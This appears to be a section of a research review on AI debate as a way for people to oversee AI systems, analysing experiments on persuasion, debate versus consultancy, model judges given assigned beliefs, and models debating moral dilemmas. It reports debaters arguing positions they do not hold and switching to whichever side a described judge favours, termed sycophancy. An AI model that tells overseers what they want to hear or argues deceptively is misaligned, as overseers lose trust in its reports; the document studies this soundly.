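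Asking a judge which debater argued better will therefore partly measure which conclusion the judge preferred. Asking judges how far the debate moved them isn't much safer, given what happened in the death penalty experiment. It is safer to measure their opinions before and after the debate and include a control group.

### Resistance to arguments from a model

The experiments with language models also mostly found some resistance but no sign of general backlash. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues described earlier, people changed their views less when the model argued against their own party. The researchers had expected the opposite. Party alignment was also the only personal characteristic they tested that still made a detectable difference after they corrected for multiple tests.

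The result is unlikely to be due to how many people were left to persuade. People mostly support proposals their party already favours, so there are fewer of them left to persuade with arguments for their party's side. If anything, this should have made arguments for the other party's side look more effective. The result doesn't show why people resisted those arguments. They may have disliked the conclusion, known more counterarguments, or distrusted a chatbot that seemed to be working for the other side.

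DiGiuseppe and Robison tested the effect of distrust directly in the experiment described earlier, in which GPT-4.1 tried to correct beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw a blank screen, and a quarter read that chatbots can be biased, without being told in which direction. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favourable to the opposing party. For half of these people, the warning also described the possible political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and showed him with a politician from that party.

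| Warning | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Biased against your party | 0.93 | 23% (95% interval 9% to 35%) |
| The same, with Altman's possible ties and photograph | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

Without a warning, 34% of participants dropped the belief entirely or switched to the economists' view, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger warning. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, and the researchers found no sign that it depended on how partisan people were. The warning weakened persuasion but did not reverse it, since people who had just read that the model was biased against their party still moved 0.86 points towards the model's position.

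A Bayesian reader would also discount a source with a known slant. DiGiuseppe and Robison lean towards motivated reasoning as the explanation, because people who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more but weren't more dismissive. That evidence is suggestive at best, since a fair-minded person who suspects a slant might also ask harder questions.

The warnings still reduced persuasion when the researchers took into account whether a belief matched the person's party. This looks more like general distrust of an opponent than a careful adjustment for bias. Suppose a Democrat believes that tax cuts pay for themselves, a view more common among Republicans, and reads that ChatGPT favours Republicans. If ChatGPT then argues against that view, its supposed slant should make the argument more credible, as when a company admits a fault in its own product. Some participants, though, may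 reasonably have decided that a biased model is unreliable about everything.

In AI debate, both debaters are often copies of one model, so a warning about the model applies to both, but it might not affect them equally. A judge who thinks the model is hostile to conservatives could dismiss the copy arguing the liberal side as biased, and trust the copy arguing the conservative side because it seems to be arguing against its own bias. One-sided conversations can't show whether judges would do this.

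### Opposing arguments at the same time

Political scientists have studied competing arguments mainly through framing experiments. A frame presents an issue in a way that emphasizes one consideration. For example, people are more likely to support allowing a rally by an extremist group when the question stresses free speech than when it stresses public safety.

Sniderman and Theriault (2004) gave some people one frame and others both opposing frames. A single frame could draw people away from the position their general principles would suggest, but people given both tended to choose the side that fitted those principles. Chong and Druckman (2007) added that competition between frames reduces their influence without eliminating it, and that a frame's strength matters more than how often people hear it. In 2010, they found that opposing messages cancel out when people receive them together.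 When days or weeks separate the messages, most people give more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one has faded.

If people return to their principles after hearing both sides, supporters and opponents will look more divided than people who heard only one side. This happens because the opposing arguments cancel out, like the two pieces of evidence that returned the Bayesian readers to 20% and 80%. Nobody has moved beyond their starting point, so this isn't polarisation in the sense that Lord and colleagues meant.

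In Guess and Coppock's minimum wage experiment, participants watched two videos and then said what the US federal minimum wage, then $7.25 an hour, should be. Those who watched two videos against raising it gave an average of $8.67, and those who watched two in favour gave $10.93. Those who watched one of each gave about $9.63, close to the $9.80 halfway between those averages. Those who watched videos on unrelated details of state wage law gave $9.23.

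Compared with the unrelated videos, seeing both sides raised the preferred wage by 60 cents among opponents of an increase and 49 cents among supporters, after adjustment for their starting views. It slightly lowered both groups' support for raising the wage at all, though these differences could easily be due to chance. The videos mentioned specific wages, which may have pushed up the dollar answers. The two groups did not move in opposite directions on either question.

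The death penalty experiment can be read the same way. One report on each side raised belief in deterrence by 0.28 points among proponents and 0.30 among opponents, compared with two inconclusive reports. Only the opponents' shift was too large to plausibly be due to chance, and it was towards the view they rejected. In Bardolph and Coulson's experiment, three arguments on each side left the average opinion unchanged.

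When the two minimum wage videos both had older presenters, preferred wages were much more spread out than after the unrelated videos, with a standard deviation of $4.28 compared with $2.77. The other pairings had smaller increases. The wider spread could reflect backlash, but it could also reflect a strong response from some people and a weak one from others.

If the arguments of two equally skilled AI debaters cancel out, the verdict will mostly reflect what the judge thought or valued beforehand. That might be acceptable on a moral question, or even the purpose of the debate, since it would help judges see which side fits their own principles. But a judge who started out wrong on a factual question would stay wrong unless the true side had an advantage that survived the other side's best reply.

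The AI persuasion experiments described so far don't show whether it does, because participants heard one side or talked to a single model that presented both. Rahman and colleagues' debates, with judges who held mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, do set two AI cases against each other, but on claims with an answer key. A similar experiment on a policy question would need four randomly assigned groups. As in the measurement of side asymmetry, let $F$, $A$ and $C$ be the average support for a fuel tax after the case for it, the case against it and neither, and let $B$ be the average after both. If the two effects simply add together,

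$$B = F + A - C.$$

With $C = 50$, $F = 58$ and $A = 44$, people who read both cases should average 52. An average of 57 would suggest that the case for the tax had cancelled most of the effect of the case against it, perhaps by exposing a false claim. Researchers could run the comparison first with two separate essays and then with debaters who answer each other, to measure the effect of rebuttal. They would also need to report results for supporters and opponents of the tax separately, in case the two groups moved further apart.

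## Debates on disputed facts before judges with strong beliefs

Researchers need factual questions on which people take sides to study how firm beliefs affect judges and still score the verdicts for accuracy. Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), who had earlier staged the debates on moral dilemmas, used technical subjects such as nuclear fusion in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. People have weaker beliefs about those subjects, but about half of the judges still started with a false belief.

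In both experiments, people were more accurate after a debate than before it, and slightly less accurate after a consultancy.

### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues drew on a dataset of claims labeled by checking them against scientific papers. They kept 121 claims that a non-expert could plausibly believe or disbelieve, and where existing beliefs might sway a person's first answer. One was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who thinks masks work might wrongly reject it because it sounds like criticism of masks.

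To find judges, the researchers surveyed 650 US residents and picked 68, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The sceptics thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The researchers also chose people who gave clear, consistent and thorough answers, so these judges were probably more careful than most people.

Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false, and the judge could question either. In a consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned side and answered the judge's questions. The models could cite web pages that the judges could not open. The researchers had searched unreliable sites for misinformation so that the false side would have something to cite. A session took about 11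 minutes, after which the judge gave a final answer and confidence. The experiment included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The paper's abstract describes the improvement as greatest for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points, which is the gap between their final accuracy in debates and in consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups, but consultancy lowered it by 7.5 points among mainstream judges and raised it by 5 points among sceptics.

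For sceptics, the final gap between debate and consultancy was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2 in the main text, although a figure caption gives p < 0.01). Debate's advantage over consultancy did not vary significantly with the judge's beliefs (p = 0.13), so the safest reading is that debate helped both groups about equally.

The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges. Someone who thinks the virus was man-made can still know that it is more dangerous for pregnant women, which was another of the claims. The experiment recruited the two groups by their general beliefs, but those beliefs did little to determine who was right about the specific claims. It is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem about correcting people's false beliefs.

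### Why consultancy hurt one group and not the other

Rahman and colleagues report session counts that show how often judges accepted the consultant's answer when it was right and when it was wrong.

| Judges | Accepted a right answer | Accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 71% |
| Sceptical | 82% | 53% |

Sceptics judged a lone advocate more accurately than mainstream judges did. They accepted right answers nearly as often and wrong ones much less often. Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust a chatbot that quotes sources. But each group had only 34 people, so a few gullible or stubborn individuals could also account for much of the difference.

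When a consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched in 133 of 223 sessions (60%). Rahman and colleagues write that these consultants often met resistance, but their counts suggest otherwise. About half of the judges who started with the correct answer gave it up after a consultant argued for the wrong one, so strong general beliefs about the pandemic did little to protect them from being persuaded by a single articulate model.

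The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness, because the debate judges were more practised and had been selected for their skill. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Accuracy before the sessions was similar (63.2% and 61.4%), so the chosen judges didn't know much more about the claims, but they may well have been better at weighing arguments. This could explain some of the ten-point gap in final accuracy. The 7-point improvement within debates doesn't depend on the comparison, though it may not hold for less careful people. The 448 debates also came from only 51 people, and verdicts by the same person tend to be similar, so the effective sample is smaller than 448.

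### Confidence

Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy after a debate than after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2.$$

Here $c_i$ is the judge's confidence in session $i$, from 0 to 1, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A judge who is 90% confident adds 0.01 to the sum when right and 0.81 when wrong.

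The human judges' Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancies. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, and people beat that only after a debate. Even then, judges who were more than 80% confident were overconfident. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so part of the gap between debates and consultancies reflects higher accuracy after debates.

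Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20 points with consultancy and 10 points with debate.

### Ten technical subjects

Carro and colleagues wanted judges who knew little about the subject, as would often be true of people supervising a more capable AI. They chose ten subjects: supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs, nuclear fusion, quantum computers, civilian spaceflight, mirror-image molecules, lab-grown embryo models, exascale supercomputers, images of black holes, and planets around other stars. For each subject, they wrote a true general belief and a false one, then ten narrower pairs of statements for the models to debate.

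The general question about fusion, for example, is whether anyone has achieved controlled fusion on Earth. One narrower pair of statements is about an experimental reactor, the Joint European Torus. The true statement is that it produced a record 59 megajoules of fusion energy, and the false one is that it never produced any plasma. Someone who thinks controlled fusion hasn't happened will tend to pick the false statement. But people's general beliefs matched their choices between the narrower statements only 67% of the time.

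The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no subject experts checked them. At least one general belief marked as true is debatable, because whether 3D printing has produced human organs depends on what counts as an organ.

The experiment had 507 participants across five conditions, and each person judged only one debate or consultancy. Carro and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, and randomly dropped some participants where one group was too large. Both groups had to be large enough to test whether debate corrects mistakes and whether it creates them.

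Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Judges read the finished debate. In consultancy, judges questioned a single copy instead.

| Condition | General belief at the start | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
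| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

After the researchers corrected for multiple tests, the overall improvement with debate was significant (p = 0.028), but none of the changes in accuracy within individual belief groups were significant.

People with a false general belief gained 24 points from debate and people with a true one gained 9, but the first group also had twice as many wrong answers to correct. Debate corrected 13 of their 36 wrong answers (36%) and 6 of the other group's 18 (33%). The COVID-19 debates show the same pattern. Converted from percentages to session counts, Rahman and colleagues' results show that sceptics corrected 38 of 82 wrong answers (46%) and mainstream judges corrected 36 of 83 (43%). The group with less accurate general beliefs did not seem harder to correct in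 either experiment, which fits the evidence in the previous section that opposed groups respond to arguments in similar ways. Debate was only a partial success, however, because people who started with a false general belief were still wrong more often than right afterwards.

Judges' confidence in a particular answer may matter more than which camp they belonged to. In the COVID-19 debates, judges who started out wrong corrected themselves 62% of the time if their confidence was below 40, but only 33% if it was above 70. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident judges gained more, but the difference was only about 4 points and could be due to chance.

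### How strong the advantage over consultancy is

Carro and colleagues report no direct test of whether debate works better than consultancy for human judges. A significant gain with debate and no gain with consultancy do not prove that it does, because the difference between the two results could be due to chance. In a rough comparison based on their figures, final accuracy was 8.9 points higher with debate than with consultancy, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 24, so debate may have no advantage.

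The judges in debates happened to start from a much lower accuracy, however, so it may be fairer to compare the changes. Accuracy rose by 16.3 points with debate and fell by 2.5 with consultancy, a difference of 18.8 points with an interval from about 2 to 36. This comparison may overstate debate's advantage, because the judges in debates started below 50% and would have tended to improve just by guessing again. The conditions were also separate studies with different average pay, from about £11 an hour for consultancy to £17 for debate, so the participants may have differed in other ways.

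Better evidence comes from how judges changed their answers. The table below shows how many judges gave up a right answer and how many corrected a wrong one, calculated from the percentages in both papers.

| Experiment | Condition | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
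| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Debate led far fewer people to abandon right answers than consultancy did, but it was no better at correcting wrong ones. This makes sense because a consultant argues unopposed for the wrong answer half the time, while a debate always includes a debater defending the right answer. In Carro and colleagues' debates, people who started out wrong were about three times as likely to switch as people who started out right. In the consultancies, the two groups were about equally likely to switch.

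Both experiments had this result, although one used repeat judges with strong views and debaters that cited sources, while the other used first-time judges with weak views and debaters that cited none.

Without an answer key, researchers could not detect this advantage. They would know only that judges in the COVID-19 experiment changed their answers in 26% of debates and 37% of consultancies.

Judges can also respond to how a debate is presented, as well as to its evidence. In a study with 369 participants, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026) found that presentation alone shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

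### Confidence and transfer in the second experiment

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, consultancy also inflated average confidence from 57 to 73, while accuracy fell to 49%. In debates, confidence rose from 58 to 68 and accuracy rose to 58%, so people remained overconfident, but less than at the start.

People who were more confident after a debate were also more often right. Among everyone who had read a debate on the question they were judging, excluding those in groups with AI judges, 61% of answers were right. Among the 28% of this pool who reported a confidence of at least 85, 75% were right. The researchers also grouped the verdicts of people who had read the same debate in threes, weighting each vote by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

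In another condition, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. For example, a participant might read a debate about US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s and then say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A reader who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should find the second question easier, which would show that the debate had corrected the general belief and not just one answer.

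Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second question after it. The 95% interval for the second figure is 49% to 67%, so these judges may have been guessing. Carro and colleagues nonetheless suggest that the benefit transfers, because 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% accuracy on the question judges had read about. But the interval for the difference between the two is −15 to 13 points, so there may have been no transfer.

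Even clear transfer would show fairly little here, because the researchers required each debater to argue consistently from the true or the false general belief, and every narrower question split the debaters the same way. A judge who worked out that supersonic airliners existed could then answer the second question by elimination. Transfer on moral questions would be harder, because a person could accept an argument about one promise and reasonably reject its extension to another.

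### Models playing the part of a believer

Both teams also used models as judges. This is cheaper than recruiting people, and it would allow debate to be used to train AI systems without a human reading every exchange. But Carro and colleagues found that commercial models were already right 84% to 93% of the time before reading anything, which left few wrong answers to correct. To create judges that started out wrong, they wrote a true or a false general belief into the model's instructions.

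| Judge | No belief given | True belief given | False belief given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

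Without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly after a debate. When the researchers assigned beliefs, debate moved GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro towards the truth whichever belief they had, but moved GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 further towards their assigned belief. Claude's shifts in the table could be chance, but the same pattern was clearer when it answered a different question on the same subject after the debate. On that question, its accuracy rose from 89% to 96% with a true belief and fell from 15% to 6% with a false one.

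This looks like the attitude polarisation that Lord and colleagues reported in 1979, though the human judges in these experiments showed no sign of it. Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude, pulling it towards the consultant's side whether its initial belief was true or false. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when the belief was false and fell from 92% to 75% when it was true.

Three small open models did worse, and none became significantly more accurate after a debate under any condition. They tended to favour whichever argument came first. With no assigned belief, Gemma-3-4B was right in 68% of debates when the true side came first and in 27% when it came second. When order has this much effect, average accuracy is a poor measure of how a model weighs arguments.

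Rahman and colleagues got a much more encouraging result. They gave GPT-4o a persona based on each human judge's age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs. GPT-4o then judged 78.5% of debates correctly when the debaters also knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with no persona, did about as well as the latter two at 70.7%, which was 19 points higher than in consultancies.

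It is odd that giving a model the beliefs of real people, half of them sceptics, should make it more accurate than those people. It suggests that the model was not reproducing their judgment. The persona judges agreed with their human counterparts on 66% of debates. If one judge is right 70% of the time and another 78%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will still agree on about

$$0.70 \times 0.78 + 0.30 \times 0.22 \approx 61\%$$

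of true-or-false questions. So knowing the person's beliefs gave only about 5 points more agreement than unrelated mistakes would. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the humans slightly more often, on 68% of debates. In consultancies, personas did help, raising agreement from 52% to 65%.

The researchers also tested model judges, but not people, on 184 claims about climate change, with similar results. The models became more accurate when a consultant argued for the correct answer and much less accurate when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Their accuracy varied less with debate. Four-fifths of the claims were true, so a judge that always answered "true" would have scored about 80%.

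### A belief in a prompt and a belief in a person

GPT-4o served as a judge in both experiments. It was right in over three-quarters of debates when given the personas of real people, half of them sceptics, but in about a quarter when given a false belief about the subject of the debate. The experiments used different questions and prompts. Rahman and colleagues' personas described a person's background and broad beliefs. Carro and colleagues gave the model a belief about the specific subject of the debate and told it not to rely on its general knowledge, though it could change its mind if the arguments were strong enough.

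Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may find these instructions contradictory. If a model keeps a false belief after a debate, it may have failed to follow the argument, or it may be obeying the instruction to answer from the assigned perspective. This ambiguity does not arise when a person reads a debate and still thinks fusion is impossible.

The models also stuck to their assigned beliefs more consistently than people stuck to their own. Before a debate, the models' answers to specific questions matched their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people. A person can hold a false general belief and still know a fact that contradicts it. In the experiments with groups of model judges, confidence in an answer was about 10 points higher when it agreed with the assigned belief, while it was 3.5 points higher when the answer was correct.

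Many of the people with false beliefs about fusion or quantum computers had probably never heard the news, which a debate can supply. The model already had this information and was acting as if it didn't, so a debate had no such gap to fill. The COVID-19 sceptics' beliefs may instead have rested on years of distrust in particular institutions, which a list of yes-or-no answers in a prompt cannot recreate.

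In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro and colleagues warned that a model judge may not replicate human judgment on subjective questions, where prior beliefs matter a great deal. Their later results support the warning even on questions of fact. Researchers could test prompted beliefs directly by checking whether the same debates change the answers of each model judge and its human counterpart. Rahman and colleagues' agreement rates are a step in that direction, but they compare only final verdicts, which can match even if one judge was persuaded and the other held that view from the start.

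## Debates between models on questions with no agreed answer

Moral dilemmas, unlike the questions about COVID-19 and nuclear fusion, have no agreed answer. The main experiment in which models debate them appears in Carro and colleagues' *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The debaters won more often when they argued for the answer they gave when asked directly. Carro and colleagues think this supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the debaters and the judge were all language models, and the results would look much the same if they tended to favour the same side.

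### The questions and the models' stances

Debate experiments with an answer key treat lying as defending a false statement. Carro and colleagues wanted to study another part of lying, that liars don't believe what they say, so they had to identify each model's position before it debated. They told the four debaters, GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to take a clear position, not a neutral one, in at most 50 words. They kept the 145 of 300 questions that had consistent answers.

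They also measured how much each model's answers varied when they asked the same question six times:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the six answers that fell into category $k$, where the three categories are the two possible stances and a failure to take either. Six identical answers give $H = 0$, a five-to-one split gives 0.45, and the maximum is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The models' averages ranged from 0.011 for Claude to 0.021 for o3. Over 145 questions, these averages allow for about three questions on which Claude's answers varied and about five for o3.

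So the stances were stable, at least when the models had to pick a side. It is less clear that the questions had no agreed answer. One was whether a judge should take a bribe to let off a plainly guilty defendant, and another was whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have. Dropping every question on which any model wavered probably removed many of the harder ones and left a larger share like these.

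### One debate, step by step

In a better dilemma from the set, you have promised to drive your brother home from hospital after minor surgery, but then you get a last-minute ticket to a concert you have wanted to attend since childhood. You can't find anyone else to help him. The models' stance was to keep the promise.

Before the debate, the researchers gave the opening debater a description of the judge, written to conflict with the debater's own stance. For this dilemma, the judge might be described as someone who believes in seizing rare chances. The debater then chose a side to defend in front of that judge, and its opponent got the other.

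The two models argued for three rounds, and neither could concede or change sides. In the sequential format, the second debater read the first one's latest argument before replying. In the simultaneous format, both wrote at the same time and saw only the arguments from earlier rounds. The researchers also ran consultancies on the same dilemmas.

One language model judged all the debates. Its instructions were to decide who had made the more convincing case and what "the right stance to take" was, then to name one of the two stances. These questions can have different answers, since a judge might think that the concert's advocate argued better and still be sure that you should collect your brother. The judge's published prompt also leaves out the description that the debaters had read. The debaters therefore seem to have been arguing to someone who loves rare chances, while the judge applied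 whatever view it already had.

The four models form six pairs, and each pair debated every dilemma twice in each format, for a total of 12 debates per dilemma in each format. In the simultaneous format, the judge read each debate twice, once with each debater's arguments first, and so gave 24 verdicts per dilemma.

### Win rates and Elo ratings

Like Khan and colleagues, Carro and colleagues averaged each model's win rate over both sides. A model that wins 90% of its debates when defending the promise and 30% when defending the concert has a win rate of 60%. In simultaneous debates, o3's win rate was 80% against Gemini, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude. Among the other three models, the most lopsided result was Claude's 63% against Gemini.

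Elo ratings, which come from chess, combine all the pairings on one scale. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

The predicted chance of winning a debate depends only on the difference between the two sides' ratings. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated side odds of ten to one. The researchers chose the ratings whose predictions came closest to the actual results.

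| Debater | Elo, simultaneous | Elo, sequential |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 110.7 | 107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

In the simultaneous debates, o3's 199-point lead over Gemini corresponds to an expected win rate of 76%, close to its actual rate of 80%.

### Which side the debaters chose

Models often abandoned their own stance when given a description of a judge who disagreed with it, but rarely did so without a description (p < 0.0001 for the difference in both debate and consultancy). Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, while GPT-4o and o3 switched more often in debate.

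Carro and colleagues call it sycophancy when a model picks the side the judge already favors. That seems a harsh word, because the instructions said the goal was to convince the judge and win. Picking that side is good strategy, and it doesn't show that the model's own answer had changed. It could still be a problem for AI debate, because both debaters choose their own answers in Irving and colleagues' original proposal. Two debaters who knew the judge's leaning might both defend it, leaving nobody to argue the other side.

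### Arguing for and against their own stance

The researchers tested whether a model argues better for its own stance by treating each model as two players, such as o3 arguing for its own stance and o3 arguing against it, and rating them separately. All four models had higher ratings when arguing for their own stance. In the sequential debates, Claude's rating when arguing for its own stance was nearly level with o3's, but its overall rating was far lower because it did much worse when arguing the other side.

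However, when GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own stance, it tended to pick those against as clearer, more relevant to the topic and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). GPT-5-chat was not told which arguments supported the model's stance, and it made three comparisons for each model on each dilemma, 1,740 in all.

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort, so people who lie tell longer and more elaborate stories, which can look like higher quality. They add that nobody knows whether the same is true of models. Length may also depend on the position being defended. "You promised" needs little support, but an argument for the concert needs more explanation, whether or not the debater believes it.

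Either way, the side that tended to lose made the better-rated arguments. This counts against the idea that sincerity helps debaters win by improving their arguments, and is consistent with the judge deciding mainly by which side it judged correct.

The judge's verdicts were also stable. On average, it picked the same side in 84.5% of the 24 verdicts on each dilemma in simultaneous debate, 85.9% of the 12 in sequential debate, and 77.7% of the eight in consultancy. Coin tosses would give about 58%, 61% and 64%, rather than 50%, because these percentages are for whichever side the judge picked more often.

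The judge's favoured side won 84.5% of verdicts, which also limits how much the debaters can have mattered. When the same two models held two simultaneous debates with the sides swapped, one model could win both only if the less favoured side won one of them. That side won 15.5% of verdicts, so one model can have won both debates in at most 31% of these swapped pairs. In the other pairs, at least 69%, the same side won regardless of which model argued it.

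Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. They may well be right, but they didn't measure those beliefs, and a judge with no leaning would also reject the case for taking a bribe nearly every time.

### The advantage of speaking second

In the sequential debates, each pair of models met 290 times. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would have won about 145 debates, and more than about 162 wins would be unlikely by chance. In every pairing except o3 against Gemini, the second speaker won far more than chance would explain.

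Speaking last should help, because the second speaker can answer an argument that its opponent cannot defend again, though Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats on questions with an answer key. The judge's prompt may also matter, because it names the second debater last. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 tended to favour whichever possible verdict came second in its instructions.

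The experiment can't separate the effect of speaking second from the effect of having the better-liked side. Carro and colleagues say that each debater argued both sides and opened at least once. Each pair debated each dilemma only twice, so the same side must have opened both times. If Claude opens for the concert in the first debate, GPT-4o has to open for the concert in the second.

It matters which side that was. The opening debater chose its side to suit the described judge, which often meant arguing against its own stance. The second speaker would then be left with the side that the models preferred. Suppose this happened in 75% of debates and the judge picked that side 85% of the time. The second speaker would win

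$$0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.15 = 67.5\%$$

of debates, or 196 of 290, even if order had no effect at all.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found the opposite order effect when people read debates between models about who was guilty in a detective story. Readers identified the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. The first speaker won about 60% of the time whether it was right or wrong. But there were only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each, so the first speakers may just have had the more plausible suspects.

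Simultaneous debates avoid the problem. The team's 2026 experiment with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used only simultaneous debates and swapped the order of the arguments.

When debaters are free to change their verdicts, the order in which they answer can affect how often they do so and how quickly they agree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, with no judge. The models had up to four rounds to agree on who was to blame. When they answered in parallel, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 0.6% to 3.1% of cases, while the other two changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When they took turns, GPT-4.1 became the most likely of the three to go along with the others. Its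 debates with Claude ended in agreement in the first round nearly 90% of the time if Claude spoke first, but 40% of the time if GPT-4.1 did.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen explain this with a statistical model that adds up influences on the log-odds of each verdict. GPT-4.1 tended to follow other models before it had given a verdict and to repeat its own verdict afterwards. Its odds of giving a verdict were 8.3 times as high if it had already given that verdict, and 9.2 times as high if it had seen another model give it earlier in the same round. The effect of seeing another model's verdict was smaller for Gemini (5.2 times) and Claude (1.03 times).

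### Sincerity or a shared preference

The same kind of sum helps to show what Carro and colleagues' results can and can't establish. Let $p$ be the probability that debater 1 beats debater 2. Then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (a_1 - a_2) + m + \ell + o + c\,(z_1 - z_2).$$

The terms are:

- $a_1$ and $a_2$, the two debaters' skill
- $m$, how much stronger the case for debater 1's side is
- $\ell$, the judge's leaning towards that side
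- $o$, the advantage of debater 1's place in the speaking order
- $c$, the effect of sincerity, where $z$ is 1 for a debater arguing its own stance and 0 for one arguing against it.

An Elo rating uses only the skill term of this equation. Swapping the sides and the order of presentation makes $m$, $\ell$ and $o$ largely cancel when researchers compare the skill of two models. It doesn't help them isolate the effect of sincerity, because if both debaters would keep the promise, the sincere debater always argues for keeping it, and a judge who would also keep it favours that debater for reasons unrelated to sincerity.

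Suppose that sincerity has no effect ($c = 0$), that the debaters are equally skilled, and that the judge picks the side it favours 85% of the time, close to the 84.5% in the experiment. Suppose also that a debater shares the judge's preference on 80% of dilemmas. A debater arguing its own stance then wins

$$0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 71\%$$

of its debates, and one arguing against its own stance wins 29%. Converted to Elo, that is a gap of about 156 points, most of the distance between o3 and Gemini. Researchers who saw it could easily conclude that models argue better for what they believe.

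The 80% is a guess, and the result depends on it.

| Dilemmas on which debater and judge agree | Wins when arguing own stance, with no effect of sincerity |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 57% |
| 80% | 71% |
| 95% | 82% |

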